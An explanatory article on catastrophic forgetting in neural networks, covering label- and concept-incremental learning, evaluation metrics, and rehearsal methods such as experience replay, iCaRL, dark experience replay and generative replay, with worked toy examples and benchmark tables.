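# Catastrophic forgetting when new labels and new concepts arrive, and concept rehearsal as a remedy

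## Catastrophic forgetting, new labels and new concepts

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of an artificial neural network to lose what it learned earlier, quickly and often almost completely, when it is trained on something new. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs, and then trains only on pictures of cows and horses, will usually stop recognising cats and dogs. People forget too, but gradually, and someone who takes up the violin does not forget how to play the piano. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to give networks the same ability. Catastrophic forgetting is also expensive. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes how companies periodically retrain whole networks from scratch on all their data, because updating them on the new data alone does not work.

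New material can bring new labels, which are answers the model did not have to give before, such as the name of another bird species. It can also bring new concepts, which are properties of the input from which the answer follows, such as a colour or a webbed foot. Most work on forgetting has dealt with labels. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) introduced benchmarks for concepts and proposed concept rehearsal as a remedy. While the model learns new material, it also revisits some past inputs and is penalised if its concept predictions on them move away from those stored earlier.

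### The first reports

Researchers in the 1980s expected new learning to disturb old learning in a network only mildly. A network learns through many small changes to its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the side effects on older material would mostly cancel out, but McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that they do not.

French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes McCloskey and Cohen's best-known experiment. They trained a standard network on the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got all of them right, then trained it on the 17 "twos" sums (2+1 up to 2+9, and 1+2 up to 9+2). Within one to five learning trials on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of them right.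 Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items in sequence and then had to recognise them. The networks' ability to tell studied items from unfamiliar ones also fell, or went up and down, as learning continued.

Very little in the twos sums was new. The digits 1 to 9 occur in both sets. The answers run from 2 to 10 in the first set and from 3 to 11 in the second, so 11 was the only answer the network had not already learned to give. It still forgot the ones sums. A network can therefore forget even when few labels or concepts are new, although new ones make forgetting harder to deal with.

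### Why nothing holds the old solution in place

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Call each stage in the sequence a task. After *t* tasks the learner should lower the average loss over everything it has met so far, and Marconato and colleagues split that average into two parts:

average loss = (1/*t*) × loss on the current task + ((*t* − 1)/*t*) × average loss on the earlier tasks

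The learner can compute the first part from the current data, but not the second, because storage is too small to hold the data from all tasks. By the tenth task, the missing part has nine tenths of the total weight. If the learner trains without it, the objective no longer includes the old tasks, so training can settle on any model weights that suit the new task, even if they perform badly on the old ones.

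Catastrophic forgetting can occur even in a model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, which multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. Task 1 has one example, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2, so *a* + *b* must equal 2. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its contribution to the error. Starting from zero, it reaches *a* = 1, *b* = 1. Task 2 also has one example, in which the input (1, 0) should give 0, so *a* must be 0. Training on task 2 changes only *a*, because *b* is multiplied by 0, and it stops at *a* = 0, *b* = 1. The model now gets task 2 right, but on task 1 it outputs 1 instead of 2.

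Yet *a* = 0, *b* = 2 solves both tasks, and a learner that alternated between the two examples would have found it. Similarly, a real network that forgets the first of two tasks when they come in sequence can learn both when their examples are mixed. Van de Ven and colleagues point out in their survey that lack of capacity therefore doesn't explain the forgetting.

French attributes catastrophic forgetting to shared weights. Storing everything in one set of weights lets a network generalise from one example to another, but it also means each new example can disturb the rest. In the toy model, forgetting occurs because both tasks use *a*. Many remedies of the 1990s reduced forgetting by making different inputs activate different parts of the network, but those that kept only a few units active at a time often made networks generalise less well to new examples.

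### Labels and concepts

Sums of handwritten digits illustrate the difference between labels and concepts. A model receives two pictures, each of one digit, and must give their sum. The sum is the label and the two digits are the concepts. The label follows from the concepts by addition, a rule that stays the same.

Labels and concepts can change independently. Suppose the first task contains pairs of digits from 0 to 4 that add up to 4 or less, and the second contains pairs of the same digits that add up to 5 or more. Every label in the second task is new, but every digit is familiar. If the first task instead contains only 4+4 and 4+5, and the second only 1+7 and 2+7, the labels are 8 and 9 in both tasks, but the digits 1, 2 and 7 are new in the second.

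A sequence of tasks is label-incremental if later tasks contain labels not seen before, and concept-incremental if later tasks contain concepts not seen before, whether or not the labels change. A sequence can be both, as in the digit-sum benchmark of Marconato and colleagues, where each task introduces two new sums in rising order, so high digits appear only in later tasks and low digits eventually disappear.

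The same paper formalises this separation by treating the data of each task as the product of three distributions: which inputs occur, which concepts each input shows, and which labels go with those concepts under the rules of the task. The mix of inputs and the rules may change between tasks, but the link from inputs to concepts may not. A picture of a 4 shows a 4 in every task, even if 4s become rare or start to count differently towards the answer. Concept rehearsal depends on this assumption. If the meaning of a concept never changes, any change in the concepts a model predicts for an old picture is forgetting unless it corrects an earlier mistake.

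The distinction also affects what a model can forget. A model that recognises digits and then applies a fixed addition rule can forget only how to recognise digits, while one that also has to learn the step from digits to sums can forget both.

Older papers use "concept" when they are writing about new labels, which can mislead anyone searching the literature. *Incremental Concept Learning via Online Generative Memory Recall* (2019) equates incremental concept learning with learning new classes, and Chang (2018), in *Concept-Oriented Deep Learning*, uses "concept-incremental" for a method that adds new classes a few at a time.

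### Whether the model knows the task

The difficulty of a sequence of tasks depends heavily on whether the model knows at test time which task an input comes from. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) illustrates this with the ten handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each. In task-incremental learning, the model is told the task and only has to choose between its two digits, such as 0 and 1. In domain-incremental learning, the model is not told the task and does not need to know it, because the possible answers, such as "even" and "odd", are the same in every task. In class-incremental learning, the model is not told the task and has to choose among all the labels seen so far, which by the last task are all ten digits.

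Knowing the task makes the problem much easier. One could keep a separate network for each task and look up the right one, so that no training overwrites anything. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) accordingly ranks the task-incremental setting as the easiest of the three. The remaining difficulty in that setting is to do better than separate networks, by letting the tasks help each other or by using fewer resources.

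In class-incremental learning, the model is not told which task a picture belongs to, so it must in effect work out both the task and the right label within it. If cats and dogs come in one task and cows and horses in a later one, the model has to tell cats from cows even though it never trains on the two together.

Suppose a network has trained on all five pairs of digits in turn but remembers only the last pair, 8 and 9. Without the hint, it labels every picture an 8 or a 9, so it scores 100% on the last task and 0% on the other four, an average of 20%. With the hint, it has only two digits to choose from on each old task, so guessing gives 50% on those tasks and raises the average to 60%, even though the network remembers nothing about them. Accuracies measured with and without the hint are therefore not comparable.

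Labels and concepts can be in different settings at the same time. In the sequence that goes from 4+4 and 4+5 to 1+7 and 2+7, the labels are domain-incremental because the possible sums are always 8 and 9, while the concepts are class-incremental because the model must choose from a growing list of digits.

### Remedies

Most remedies either replace the missing part of the loss or limit changes to the old weights. Rehearsal, also called replay, trains on old material together with the new. The old material can be a small store of past examples or the output of a generative model that imitates them. Other methods penalize weight changes. The best known is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. It estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks from how strongly a small change in it would affect the loss, then penalizes changes to the important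 weights more heavily. Distillation trains the model to reproduce the outputs of its earlier version. In learning without forgetting, a 2017 method by Li and Hoiem, the model does this on the new task's inputs, so it needs no old data. This tends to work when old and new inputs are similar, but may not when they differ. A network can also grow, with frozen parts for old tasks and added parts for new ones, but then it must be told or must infer which parts to use for each input. Many methods combine these ideas, and concept rehearsal uses both replay and distillation.

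For new labels, the choice between replay and weight penalties matters a great deal. In the two-weight model, a penalty that protects *a* and *b* separately can only stop *a* somewhere between 1 and 0. A stronger penalty reduces the error on task 1 but increases the error on task 2. Replaying the one old example moves *b* to 2, which the penalty never does because fitting the new example doesn't require it. Lesort (2020), in *Continual Learning*, argues on theoretical grounds that weight penalties cannot teach a network to distinguish data from different stages of training, whereas replay brings those data together. The survey by van de Ven and colleagues finds that such penalties have had some success when the model knows the task or when the possible answers stay fixed, but that they often perform poorly in class-incremental learning.

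### Measuring what a model keeps

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced the usual way to record results. After training on each task, the experimenter tests the model on every task in the sequence, including those still to come, and enters the accuracies in a table. Here is an invented example with three tasks of equal size, where an untrained model scores 10% on each.

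| Accuracy (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average over tasks learned so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 95 | 10 | 10 | 95 |
| After task 2 | 60 | 94 | 12 | 77 |
| After task 3 | 40 | 55 | 93 | 62.7 |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row: (40 + 55 + 93) / 3 = 62.7.

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on each task from when the model learned it to the end of training. Accuracy fell from 95 to 40 on task 1 and from 94 to 55 on task 2. The model learned task 3 last, so its accuracy had no time to change. Backward transfer is therefore (−55 − 39 + 0) / 3 = −31.3. The negative value means that the model forgot some of what it had learned. It would be positive if learning later tasks had improved accuracy on earlier ones.

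Forward transfer is the accuracy on the next task before training on it, minus an untrained model's accuracy on that task. The model scored 10 on task 2 and 12 on task 3 just before training on them, which gives (0 + 2) / 2 = 1. Learning the earlier tasks hardly helped with the later ones. Average incremental accuracy is the mean of the table's last column, (95 + 77 + 62.7) / 3 = 78.2.

Papers calculate forgetting differently. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato leave the last task out of backward transfer, since its accuracy cannot have changed, and so divide by two here instead of three, which gives −47. Marconato and colleagues divide by all three and reverse the subtraction, so the same forgetting comes out as +31.3. Dividing by all the tasks is convenient because the final average accuracy then equals the average just after learning each task minus the forgetting. Here the model scored 95, 94 and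 93 just after learning the three tasks, an average of 94, and its final average is 94 − 31.3 = 62.7.

None of these measures is enough on its own. A model that learns the first task perfectly and then learns nothing more has a backward transfer of zero, the same as a model that learns every task and forgets nothing. Average incremental accuracy is slightly inflated because it includes the score after task 1, when there was nothing yet to forget. All four measures also count only correct answers, so they can miss knowledge that a network still retains. French describes experiments by Hetherington and Seidenberg in which networks that seemed to have lost everything relearned the old material very quickly, though later work found that some forgetting is more thorough.

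For models that predict concepts, the experimenter can fill in a second table with concept accuracies, which may not match the label accuracies in the first. For example, a model that mistakes a 1 for a 2 and a 7 for a 6 will still give the correct sum, 8, when it sees 1+7.

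## Replaying stored examples when new image classes arrive

Most research on replay uses image classifiers that learn new classes in groups, called tasks, and the images have no concept labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, which might be split into five tasks of two classes each. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training pictures in 100 classes, and other experiments use parts of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Most of these experiments are class-incremental, meaning the model is not told at test time which task an image comes from.

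### Filling a buffer and replaying it

Experience replay is rehearsal with stored examples. It keeps old pictures in a replay buffer of fixed size *B*. The pictures are usually chosen by reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of a stream whose length isn't known in advance. The first *B* pictures fill the buffer. After that, when the *n*th picture arrives, the algorithm draws a random whole number from 1 to *n*. If the number is *B* or less, the new picture replaces the one in that slot. Otherwise the algorithm discards the new picture.

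Every picture seen so far then has the same chance, *B*/*n*, of being in the buffer. For the newest picture, this follows directly from the draw. An older picture was in the buffer with probability *B*/(*n* − 1) before the *n*th arrived, and the new arrival pushes it out with probability 1/*n*, so it is still there with probability *B*/(*n* − 1) × (*n* − 1)/*n* = *B*/*n*. With 200 slots and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, each picture has a 0.4% chance of being kept, which leaves about 20 pictures per class.

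Reservoir sampling works without knowing when one task ends and another begins, but it can miss a class when the buffer is tiny. With 20 slots and ten equally common classes, any given class has about a 12% chance of having no picture in the buffer. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) compares reservoir sampling with reserving a fixed number of slots for each class. Reserved slots ensure that every class is present, but the old pictures in them never change, so the model may overfit them more.

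In replay, the learner draws a batch of old pictures from the buffer for each batch of new ones and takes one training step on the two combined. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) calls the number of old pictures per new one the replay ratio, and uses a ratio of 1 by default.

A buffer can work even if it holds only a small fraction of past examples. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) trained agents on a sequence of tasks lasting 900 million frames of simulated experience. A buffer of 5 million frames led to only slightly more forgetting than one of 450 million. Image classification benchmarks, however, often allow only a few hundred stored examples.

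### iCaRL

*iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) combined replay with two other ideas. Its classifier computes a list of numbers for each picture, called features, and its last layer turns them into a score for each class. The buffer holds at most *K* pictures, called exemplars, divided equally among the classes seen so far. For CIFAR-100, *K* was 2,000, so each class had 200 exemplars after ten classes and 20 after all 100.

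iCaRL chooses exemplars one at a time. At each step it adds the picture that brings the average features of the chosen exemplars closest to the average features of the whole class. This produces a list in order of priority. When new classes arrive and the old ones must give up space, iCaRL deletes exemplars from the end of each list, and those that remain still approximate the class average well.

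Before training on new classes, iCaRL runs the current network on all the new images and all the exemplars and records its scores for the old classes. It then trains the network to give the correct answer for the new classes and, through distillation, to reproduce the recorded scores for the old classes.

After training, iCaRL classifies a new picture by averaging the features of each class's exemplars and choosing the class with the nearest average. It ignores the network's last layer because that layer keeps a separate set of weights for each class, and those weights become outdated when the features change. iCaRL recomputes the averages from the exemplars with the current network, so they stay up to date.

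Rebuffi and colleagues removed these parts one by one. The table shows average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100, in percent.

| Classes per task | iCaRL | Last layer instead of nearest average | No distillation | Exemplars in training only | Distillation without exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0 | 36.6 | 57.6 | 57.0 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 44.4 |
| 50 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |

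Stored images matter most when classes arrive in many small groups. With two classes per task, plain replay did as well as the full iCaRL method, while the accuracy of distillation without exemplars nearly collapsed. With only two large tasks, distillation alone beat plain replay. Averages of the selected exemplars also worked nearly as well as true class averages, which require keeping all the data. When Rebuffi and colleagues switched to true averages, accuracy with ten classes per task rose only from 64.1% to 64.5%.

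### Dark experience replay

A label records only the right answer. The network's raw scores, called logits, contain more. For a picture of a cat they might be 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and −3 for "truck", which also records that this cat looks rather like a dog. Dark experience replay (DER), which Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues introduced in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020), stores each picture *x* with the logits *z* that the network gave it at the time, and later penalises the network if its current logits *h*(*x*) differ:

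DER loss = loss on the new batch + *α* × average of ‖*z* − *h*(*x*)‖² over a batch from the buffer

The double bars denote the length of the difference between the two lists of scores, and *α* sets how much the old scores count. DER++ also stores the label *y* and adds ordinary replay:

DER++ loss = DER loss + *β* × average label loss over a second batch from the buffer

Setting both *α* and *β* to 0.5 gave stable results. Concept rehearsal later applied the same idea to concept predictions.

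iCaRL takes its old scores from one network, saved when a task ends. DER records them as pictures enter the buffer, at any point in training, so it can use reservoir sampling and needs no task boundaries. The drawback is that some logits come from a network that was still heavily biased towards the previous task. The labels in DER++ help to correct such cases.

Buzzega and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, split into ten. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, from random weights. The table gives final average accuracy, in percent, over ten runs.

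| Method | CIFAR-10, buffer 200 | 500 | 5,120 | Tiny ImageNet, buffer 200 | 500 | 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 44.8 | 57.7 | 82.5 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 27.4 |
| iCaRL | 49.0 | 47.6 | 55.1 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| DER | 61.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 | 11.9 | 17.8 | 36.7 |
| DER++ | 64.9 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 11.0 | 19.4 | 39.0 |

Training with no protection against forgetting scored 19.6% on CIFAR-10 and 7.9% on Tiny ImageNet. Training on all the classes at once scored 92.2% and 60.0%. The online version of elastic weight consolidation did no better than training with no protection.

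A buffer of 200 images holds about one per class on Tiny ImageNet, and no method scored well there. With 5,120 stored images on CIFAR-10, DER++ came within seven percentage points of the accuracy reached by training on all the data at once, but that buffer holds a tenth of the training set. Experience replay with 200 stored images scored 91.2% on CIFAR-10 when the model was told which task each image came from and 44.8% when it was not. The network could still distinguish two classes it had learned together, and most of its errors came from confusing classes from different tasks.

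Buzzega and colleagues also trained new networks on only the final buffers. A network trained on DER's buffer did better than one trained on ordinary replay's buffer, most clearly when the buffers were small. This result supports the idea that logits carry extra information about the old classes.

### Outnumbered old classes

When the last CIFAR-10 task begins, a buffer of 200 pictures holds about 25 from each of the eight old classes, while each new class has 5,000. If the learner pools the two sets and draws batches from the pool, *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) gives the expected share of old pictures in a batch as buffer size divided by pool size, which here is 200/10,200, or about 2%. Training therefore mostly rewards the network for raising the scores of the new classes and rarely penalises it for labelling an old picture as a new class.

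The result is a bias towards new classes. Rebuffi and colleagues examined the labels that different networks predicted after learning CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. The network with no protection against forgetting predicted only classes from the last task. The one trained with distillation but no stored examples still favoured recent classes. iCaRL's predictions were spread almost evenly over all 100 classes, probably in large part because it compares an image's features with the average features of each class's stored examples, which doesn't favour new classes.

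A replay ratio of 1 reduces the imbalance but does not remove it. In the last CIFAR-10 task, each new class would make up a quarter of every batch and each old class only about 6%. Some methods therefore correct the scores. *DRDN* (2026) describes how two of them, BiC and WA, rebalance old and new classes after each task.

If a learner replays only eight pictures per step, it cannot cover 100 classes, and chance leaves some classes unrehearsed for many steps. In *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026), on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, the longest 1% of these gaps lasted at least 34 steps when the learner drew pictures independently. Limiting the gaps raised accuracy by 2.1 points there and by 1.5 points on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. With 32 replayed pictures per step, the gaps were much shorter and limiting them made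 no measurable difference.

### Overfitting the buffer

Replaying more often repeats the same stored pictures, which the network can then memorise. With one stored picture replayed per new picture, one pass over 10,000 new pictures draws 10,000 times from a buffer of 200, so the network sees each stored picture about 50 times. Over the 50 passes per task that Buzzega and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, it would see each stored picture about 2,500 times and each new picture 50 times.

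*Rehearsal revealed* (Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars, 2021) examined why replay works even though the model memorises the stored examples, and what harm the memorising does. The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10, each split into five tasks of two classes, and the first five tasks of Mini-ImageNet, with five classes each. The buffers held 50 pictures per task for the digits and 100 per task for the other two datasets, and each batch had ten new pictures and ten old ones. Compared with training with no protection against forgetting, replay raised average accuracy by 60 points on the digits, 9 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on Mini-ImageNet.

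Verwimp and colleagues then compared the network's weights after the first task with its weights after later tasks. The loss on the first task can be pictured as a landscape, with a height for every possible setting of the weights, in which training moves downhill. They computed this loss at points on the straight line between the two settings. If the settings lay in different valleys, the loss would rise to a hump and fall again, but it rose steadily, both after the second task and after the fifth, which suggests that they lay in the same valley. Networks that had replayed different random buffers also ended up in the same valley as each other. On this account, replay works because it keeps the network in the valley it reached on the first task.

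But the network ends up at the edge of the valley, the region of weights where the loss on the stored pictures is low. When a new task starts, the network already gets the stored pictures right, so their loss is close to zero and they barely affect the weights. The new pictures move the weights towards the new task's solution until the rising loss on the stored pictures balances their effect. A handful of pictures is a poor guide to where the first task's loss starts to rise, and the loss on the full first task is already high at this point. On Mini-ImageNet, the network's loss on the stored pictures fell to zero while its loss on the first task's test pictures went up.

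To test this explanation, Verwimp and colleagues added 1 to 20 training steps on the buffer alone at the end of each task, which should pull the weights back from the edge. With 100 stored pictures in total, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.3% on the digits and from 25.7% to 29.8% on Mini-ImageNet. With 1,000 pictures, the gains were only 1.6 and 0.8 points, which fits the explanation because a larger buffer is harder to overfit. On CIFAR-10, the gains were at most 1.1 points, about as large as the variation between runs.

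*On Tiny Episodic Memories* had reached a more optimistic conclusion. It found that replaying even a very small buffer helped on old tasks, and argued that the new data keep the network from overfitting the stored examples. Its evidence came from digits rotated by different angles, where the old and new tasks are closely related. Verwimp and colleagues accept that new data can have this effect when tasks are similar, but argue that dissimilar tasks pull the weights towards the edge instead.

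GDumb is an embarrassing baseline for replay methods. It only collects a balanced buffer of examples and, when a classifier is needed, trains a new network on that buffer from scratch, yet it outperformed many continual learning methods. Verwimp and colleagues suggest that a network trained on the tasks in order has to stay within an ever smaller region of weights that suits all of them, while a new network has no such constraint.

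### Rehearsing during or after the new task

*Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mathematically compares two rehearsal schedules. Concurrent rehearsal mixes old examples with new ones, as ordinary replay does. Sequential rehearsal finishes the new task first, then revisits the old tasks one by one, starting with the oldest.

In the linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and each task *i* has its own true weights *w*ᵢ. The inputs are random, and the model has more weights than current and stored examples combined. Each round of training fits its examples exactly while changing the weights as little as possible. The buffer is split evenly among the old tasks and, unlike a real replay buffer, contains examples the model has never trained on. The error on a task is the squared distance between the learned weights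 and the true ones.

For two tasks, sequential rehearsal forgets less exactly when

(*ξ*₁‖*w*₁ − *w*₂‖² + *ξ*₂*σ*²) / ‖*w*₁‖² > 1

where *σ* is the noise level and *ξ*₁ and *ξ*₂ are positive constants that depend on the sizes of the model, the data and the buffer. A condition of the same form, with other constants, decides which schedule has the lower average error over both tasks. The more the tasks differ, the better sequential rehearsal does. For longer sequences Deng and colleagues have no exact condition, but they prove that sequential rehearsal wins on both measures in an extreme case where the true weights of all tasks are at right angles to each other.

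Two-weight models show why either schedule can work better than the other. In the model from the previous section, concurrent rehearsal finds the weights that solve both tasks, *a* = 0 and *b* = 2. Sequential rehearsal learns the new task first and then replays the old example. The replay moves the weights from *a* = 0, *b* = 1 to *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1.5, which makes the model slightly worse at the new task.

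Now suppose the tasks conflict. In the old task the answer equals the first input, and in the new one it is minus the first input. The old example is (1, 0), with answer 1, and the new one is (1, 0.1), with answer −1. Only *a* = 1, *b* = −20 fits both, so concurrent rehearsal ends with a second weight of −20, when the correct value for both tasks is 0. Sequential rehearsal ends at *a* = 1, *b* ≈ −0.2, which is almost perfect for the old task and wrong for the new one, but far closer to both sets of true weights than the concurrent solution.

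Deng and colleagues then built a hybrid method for real networks. It compares the directions in which the old and new tasks would push the weights, rehearses similar tasks concurrently and postpones a dissimilar one until afterwards. In their experiments it postponed at most one task. On CIFAR-100, the hybrid raised accuracy over concurrent rehearsal from 68.4% to 69.9% with five tasks and from 68.0% to 72.3% with 20 tasks. When they corrupted the pictures of one task in Tiny ImageNet to make it more different, the hybrid reduced the average loss of accuracy on old tasks from 15.2 to 1.9 points.

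However, these networks were given the task at test time. Without that information, rehearsing only old classes could shift the bias in the scores from the new classes to the old ones. Results from Verwimp and colleagues suggest that a few steps on the buffer afterwards can also help networks that aren't given the task, but their networks had also replayed stored examples while learning the new classes.

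### Replay with pretrained weights

Many recent systems start from a network already trained on millions of pictures. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, a software library for comparing methods, describe a shift from learning features from scratch to making good use of a pretrained network's features. These systems no longer need to replay old pictures to build good features, but they still have to keep the classifier consistent across tasks.

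*Integrating Task-Specific and Universal Adapters for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) directly compares its method, TUNA, with replay methods. TUNA trains a small add-on module, called an adapter, for each task and also merges the adapters into one general module. It stores the mean and variance of each class's features instead of pictures. All the methods started from the same vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and learned the classes in ten tasks. The table gives the final accuracy, in percent, of TUNA and three of the replay methods.

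| Method | Stored pictures per class | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 20 | 73.9 | 60.7 |
| FOSTER | 20 | 84.9 | 74.5 |
| TagFex | 20 | 89.3 | 78.5 |
| TUNA | 0 | 92.2 | 81.0 |

Pretraining did not make replay useless, since TagFex came within three points, but stored pictures no longer guarantee an advantage. In the same study, with CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks instead of ten, SimpleCIL reached 81.3% by only comparing each picture with the average pretrained features of each class, while iCaRL got 73.9%. On ImageNet-R, whose drawings and sculptures look less like ordinary photographs, SimpleCIL reached only 54.6%, behind iCaRL. Simple averages seem to be enough when the pretrained features already separate the new classes, but less so otherwise. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) criticizes iCaRL's nearest-average rule, arguing that one average describes a class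 poorly, and represents each class by several linked points instead.

Results are more mixed when the model sees each picture only once. *PROL* (2025) stores no pictures and instead trains prompts, small learned additions to a pretrained network's input. It beat two other pretrained methods, RanPAC and RanDumb, by 20 to 35 points on most datasets even when they used replay, but only roughly matched them on a dataset of bird species. Without replay, RanPAC and RanDumb did very poorly, so whether a pretrained model needs stored pictures depends heavily on the method.

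Pretraining can also make replay more effective. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on robot control, using a replay sample size of 100 for every model. Two pretrained models completed 84% and 94% of tasks on average, while three models without such pretraining completed 61% to 77% and forgot far more.

*DRDN* notes that prompt methods get much worse without pretraining. Methods that store no examples have also improved in that setting, at least compared with replay methods that use small buffers. *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse* (2025) keeps the features of different classes well apart as the number of classes grows. Without a buffer, it scored 24.4% on Tiny ImageNet, more than any replay method in its comparison scored with 500 stored images. SPARC, the method in *Continual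 Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates* (2025), beat every replay method in its comparison when those methods stored 200 images, but was only competitive with them when they stored 500.

Methods that store no images can still store other data, such as adapters, and Li and colleagues propose counting everything a method keeps in megabytes. The 2,000 exemplars in the CIFAR-100 comparison take up about 6 MB. TUNA stores no exemplars, but if it puts an adapter in each of the transformer's 12 layers, its ten adapters take up about 12 MB, more than the exemplars. On ImageNet-R, the 4,000 exemplars would take up about 600 MB uncompressed at the transformer's input size, while the adapters would still take up only about 12 MB.

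*Forget Forgetting* (2025) assumes that storage is abundant, which makes training time the main constraint. It varies the number of CIFAR-100 exemplars from 20 per class to all 500. Its method, which consolidates the network's weights, trained about as quickly as plain replay, the fastest method tested, and took a fifth of the time that BiC and FOSTER did. When the buffer held more than 16% of the data, the method was also more accurate than every other method that did not enlarge the network.

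## Replaying generated examples of old classes

A learner that cannot keep old pictures can train on generated substitutes. Anthony Robins proposed the first version of this idea, pseudo-rehearsal, in 1995. Before a network learns anything new, the experimenter feeds it random inputs and records its outputs. The network then trains on these input-output pairs together with the new data. Robins repeated some of Ratcliff's experiments, in which small feedforward networks learned sets of patterns, and found that pseudo-rehearsal protected the old patterns without access to them.

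How well rehearsal with random inputs works depends on which inputs are drawn. In the two-weight model, *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 after the first task, so the random input (0.5, 2) gives 2.5. Training on that pair and the new example, where (1, 0) should give 0, leads to *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.25. The old example (1, 1) then gives 1.25, which is slightly closer to the correct answer of 2 than the 1 the model would give without rehearsal. The random input (2, 0.5) also gives 2.5, but training with it instead leads to *b* = 5, so the old example gives 5, which is worse than no rehearsal. Random inputs help when they resemble the old data, but random pixels almost never look like a photograph or a digit.

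### Deep generative replay

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, replaced the random inputs with pictures from a generative model. Their learner consists of a generator, which produces imitations of past pictures, and a solver, which classifies them. The generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN). It trains against a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell its pictures from real ones. When a new task arrives, the old generator draws pictures, the old solver labels them, and a new solver minimises

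loss = *r* × loss on new examples + (1 − *r*) × loss on generated examples with the old solver's labels

where *r* is the share of real data. A new generator trains on the same mixture of pictures, so that it can imitate the old and the new classes next time.

When handwritten digits (MNIST) were split into five tasks of two digits each, replaying generated pictures worked almost as well as replaying all the real past pictures. Replaying random noise with the old solver's outputs, which is essentially pseudo-rehearsal, did not prevent the network from forgetting the earlier digits. In principle the method is as good as its generator, because if the generated pictures matched the old data perfectly, training would be equivalent to training on everything at once. Shin and colleagues already saw some loss of accuracy on SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.

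### Recalling old classes in equal numbers

When a generator doesn't take a class as input, the old classifier has to label each generated picture, and it sometimes gets the label wrong. *Incremental Concept Learning via Online Generative Memory Recall* (Li, Dong and Hu, 2019), which uses "concept" to mean a class, instead uses a conditional GAN, which generates a picture of a given class from the class label and random noise.

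The classifier turns a picture into a list of features and keeps one vector of the same length for each class. It measures the squared distance *d*ⱼ from the features to the vector of each class *j*, and the probability of class *j* is e^(−*d*ⱼ) divided by the sum of such terms over all classes. When new classes arrive, training goes as follows:

1. Add a vector for each new class.
2. Train the classifier on batches that mix real pictures of the new classes with pictures of the old classes from the existing generator.
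3. Create a new generator with fresh weights and train it on the same kind of mixed batches.
4. Use the new generator for the next task.

Each batch is balanced across classes, so with *M*ₒ old classes, *M*ₙ new ones and a batch of *B* pictures, the old classes together get *M*ₒ*B*/(*M*ₒ + *M*ₙ) pictures. In the last of five two-class tasks, a batch of 64 contains about 51 generated pictures and 13 real ones, or six or seven per class. The generator draws new pictures for every batch, and the learner never stores them.

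The classifier's loss also has a contrastive term, which is meant to limit how much the weights change. It penalises a picture whose features lie further than a margin *η* from the vector of its own class, or closer than 4*η* to the vector of any other class. The second half of the printed formula has the wrong sign and would pull pictures towards the wrong classes, but the intention is clear from the text. Without this term, the features of one class spread out widely, and Li, Dong and Hu argue that fitting new classes then changes the weights more.

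They tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and SVHN, each split into five tasks of two classes. The table gives average incremental accuracy, in percent. They reimplemented deep generative replay and MeRGAN, another conditional-GAN method, for the comparison, but left out a part of MeRGAN that further reduces forgetting.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
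| Deep generative replay | 90.2 | 61.3 | 52.3 |
| MeRGAN | 96.5 | 77.3 | 64.2 |
| Li, Dong and Hu | 98.6 | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| … without the contrastive term | 97.2 | 78.8 | 69.6 |
| … with unbalanced batches | 95.2 | 73.4 | 58.5 |
| … with a stored set of generated pictures | 93.2 | 54.4 | 43.2 |
| All data at once | 99.2 | 93.0 | 96.1 |

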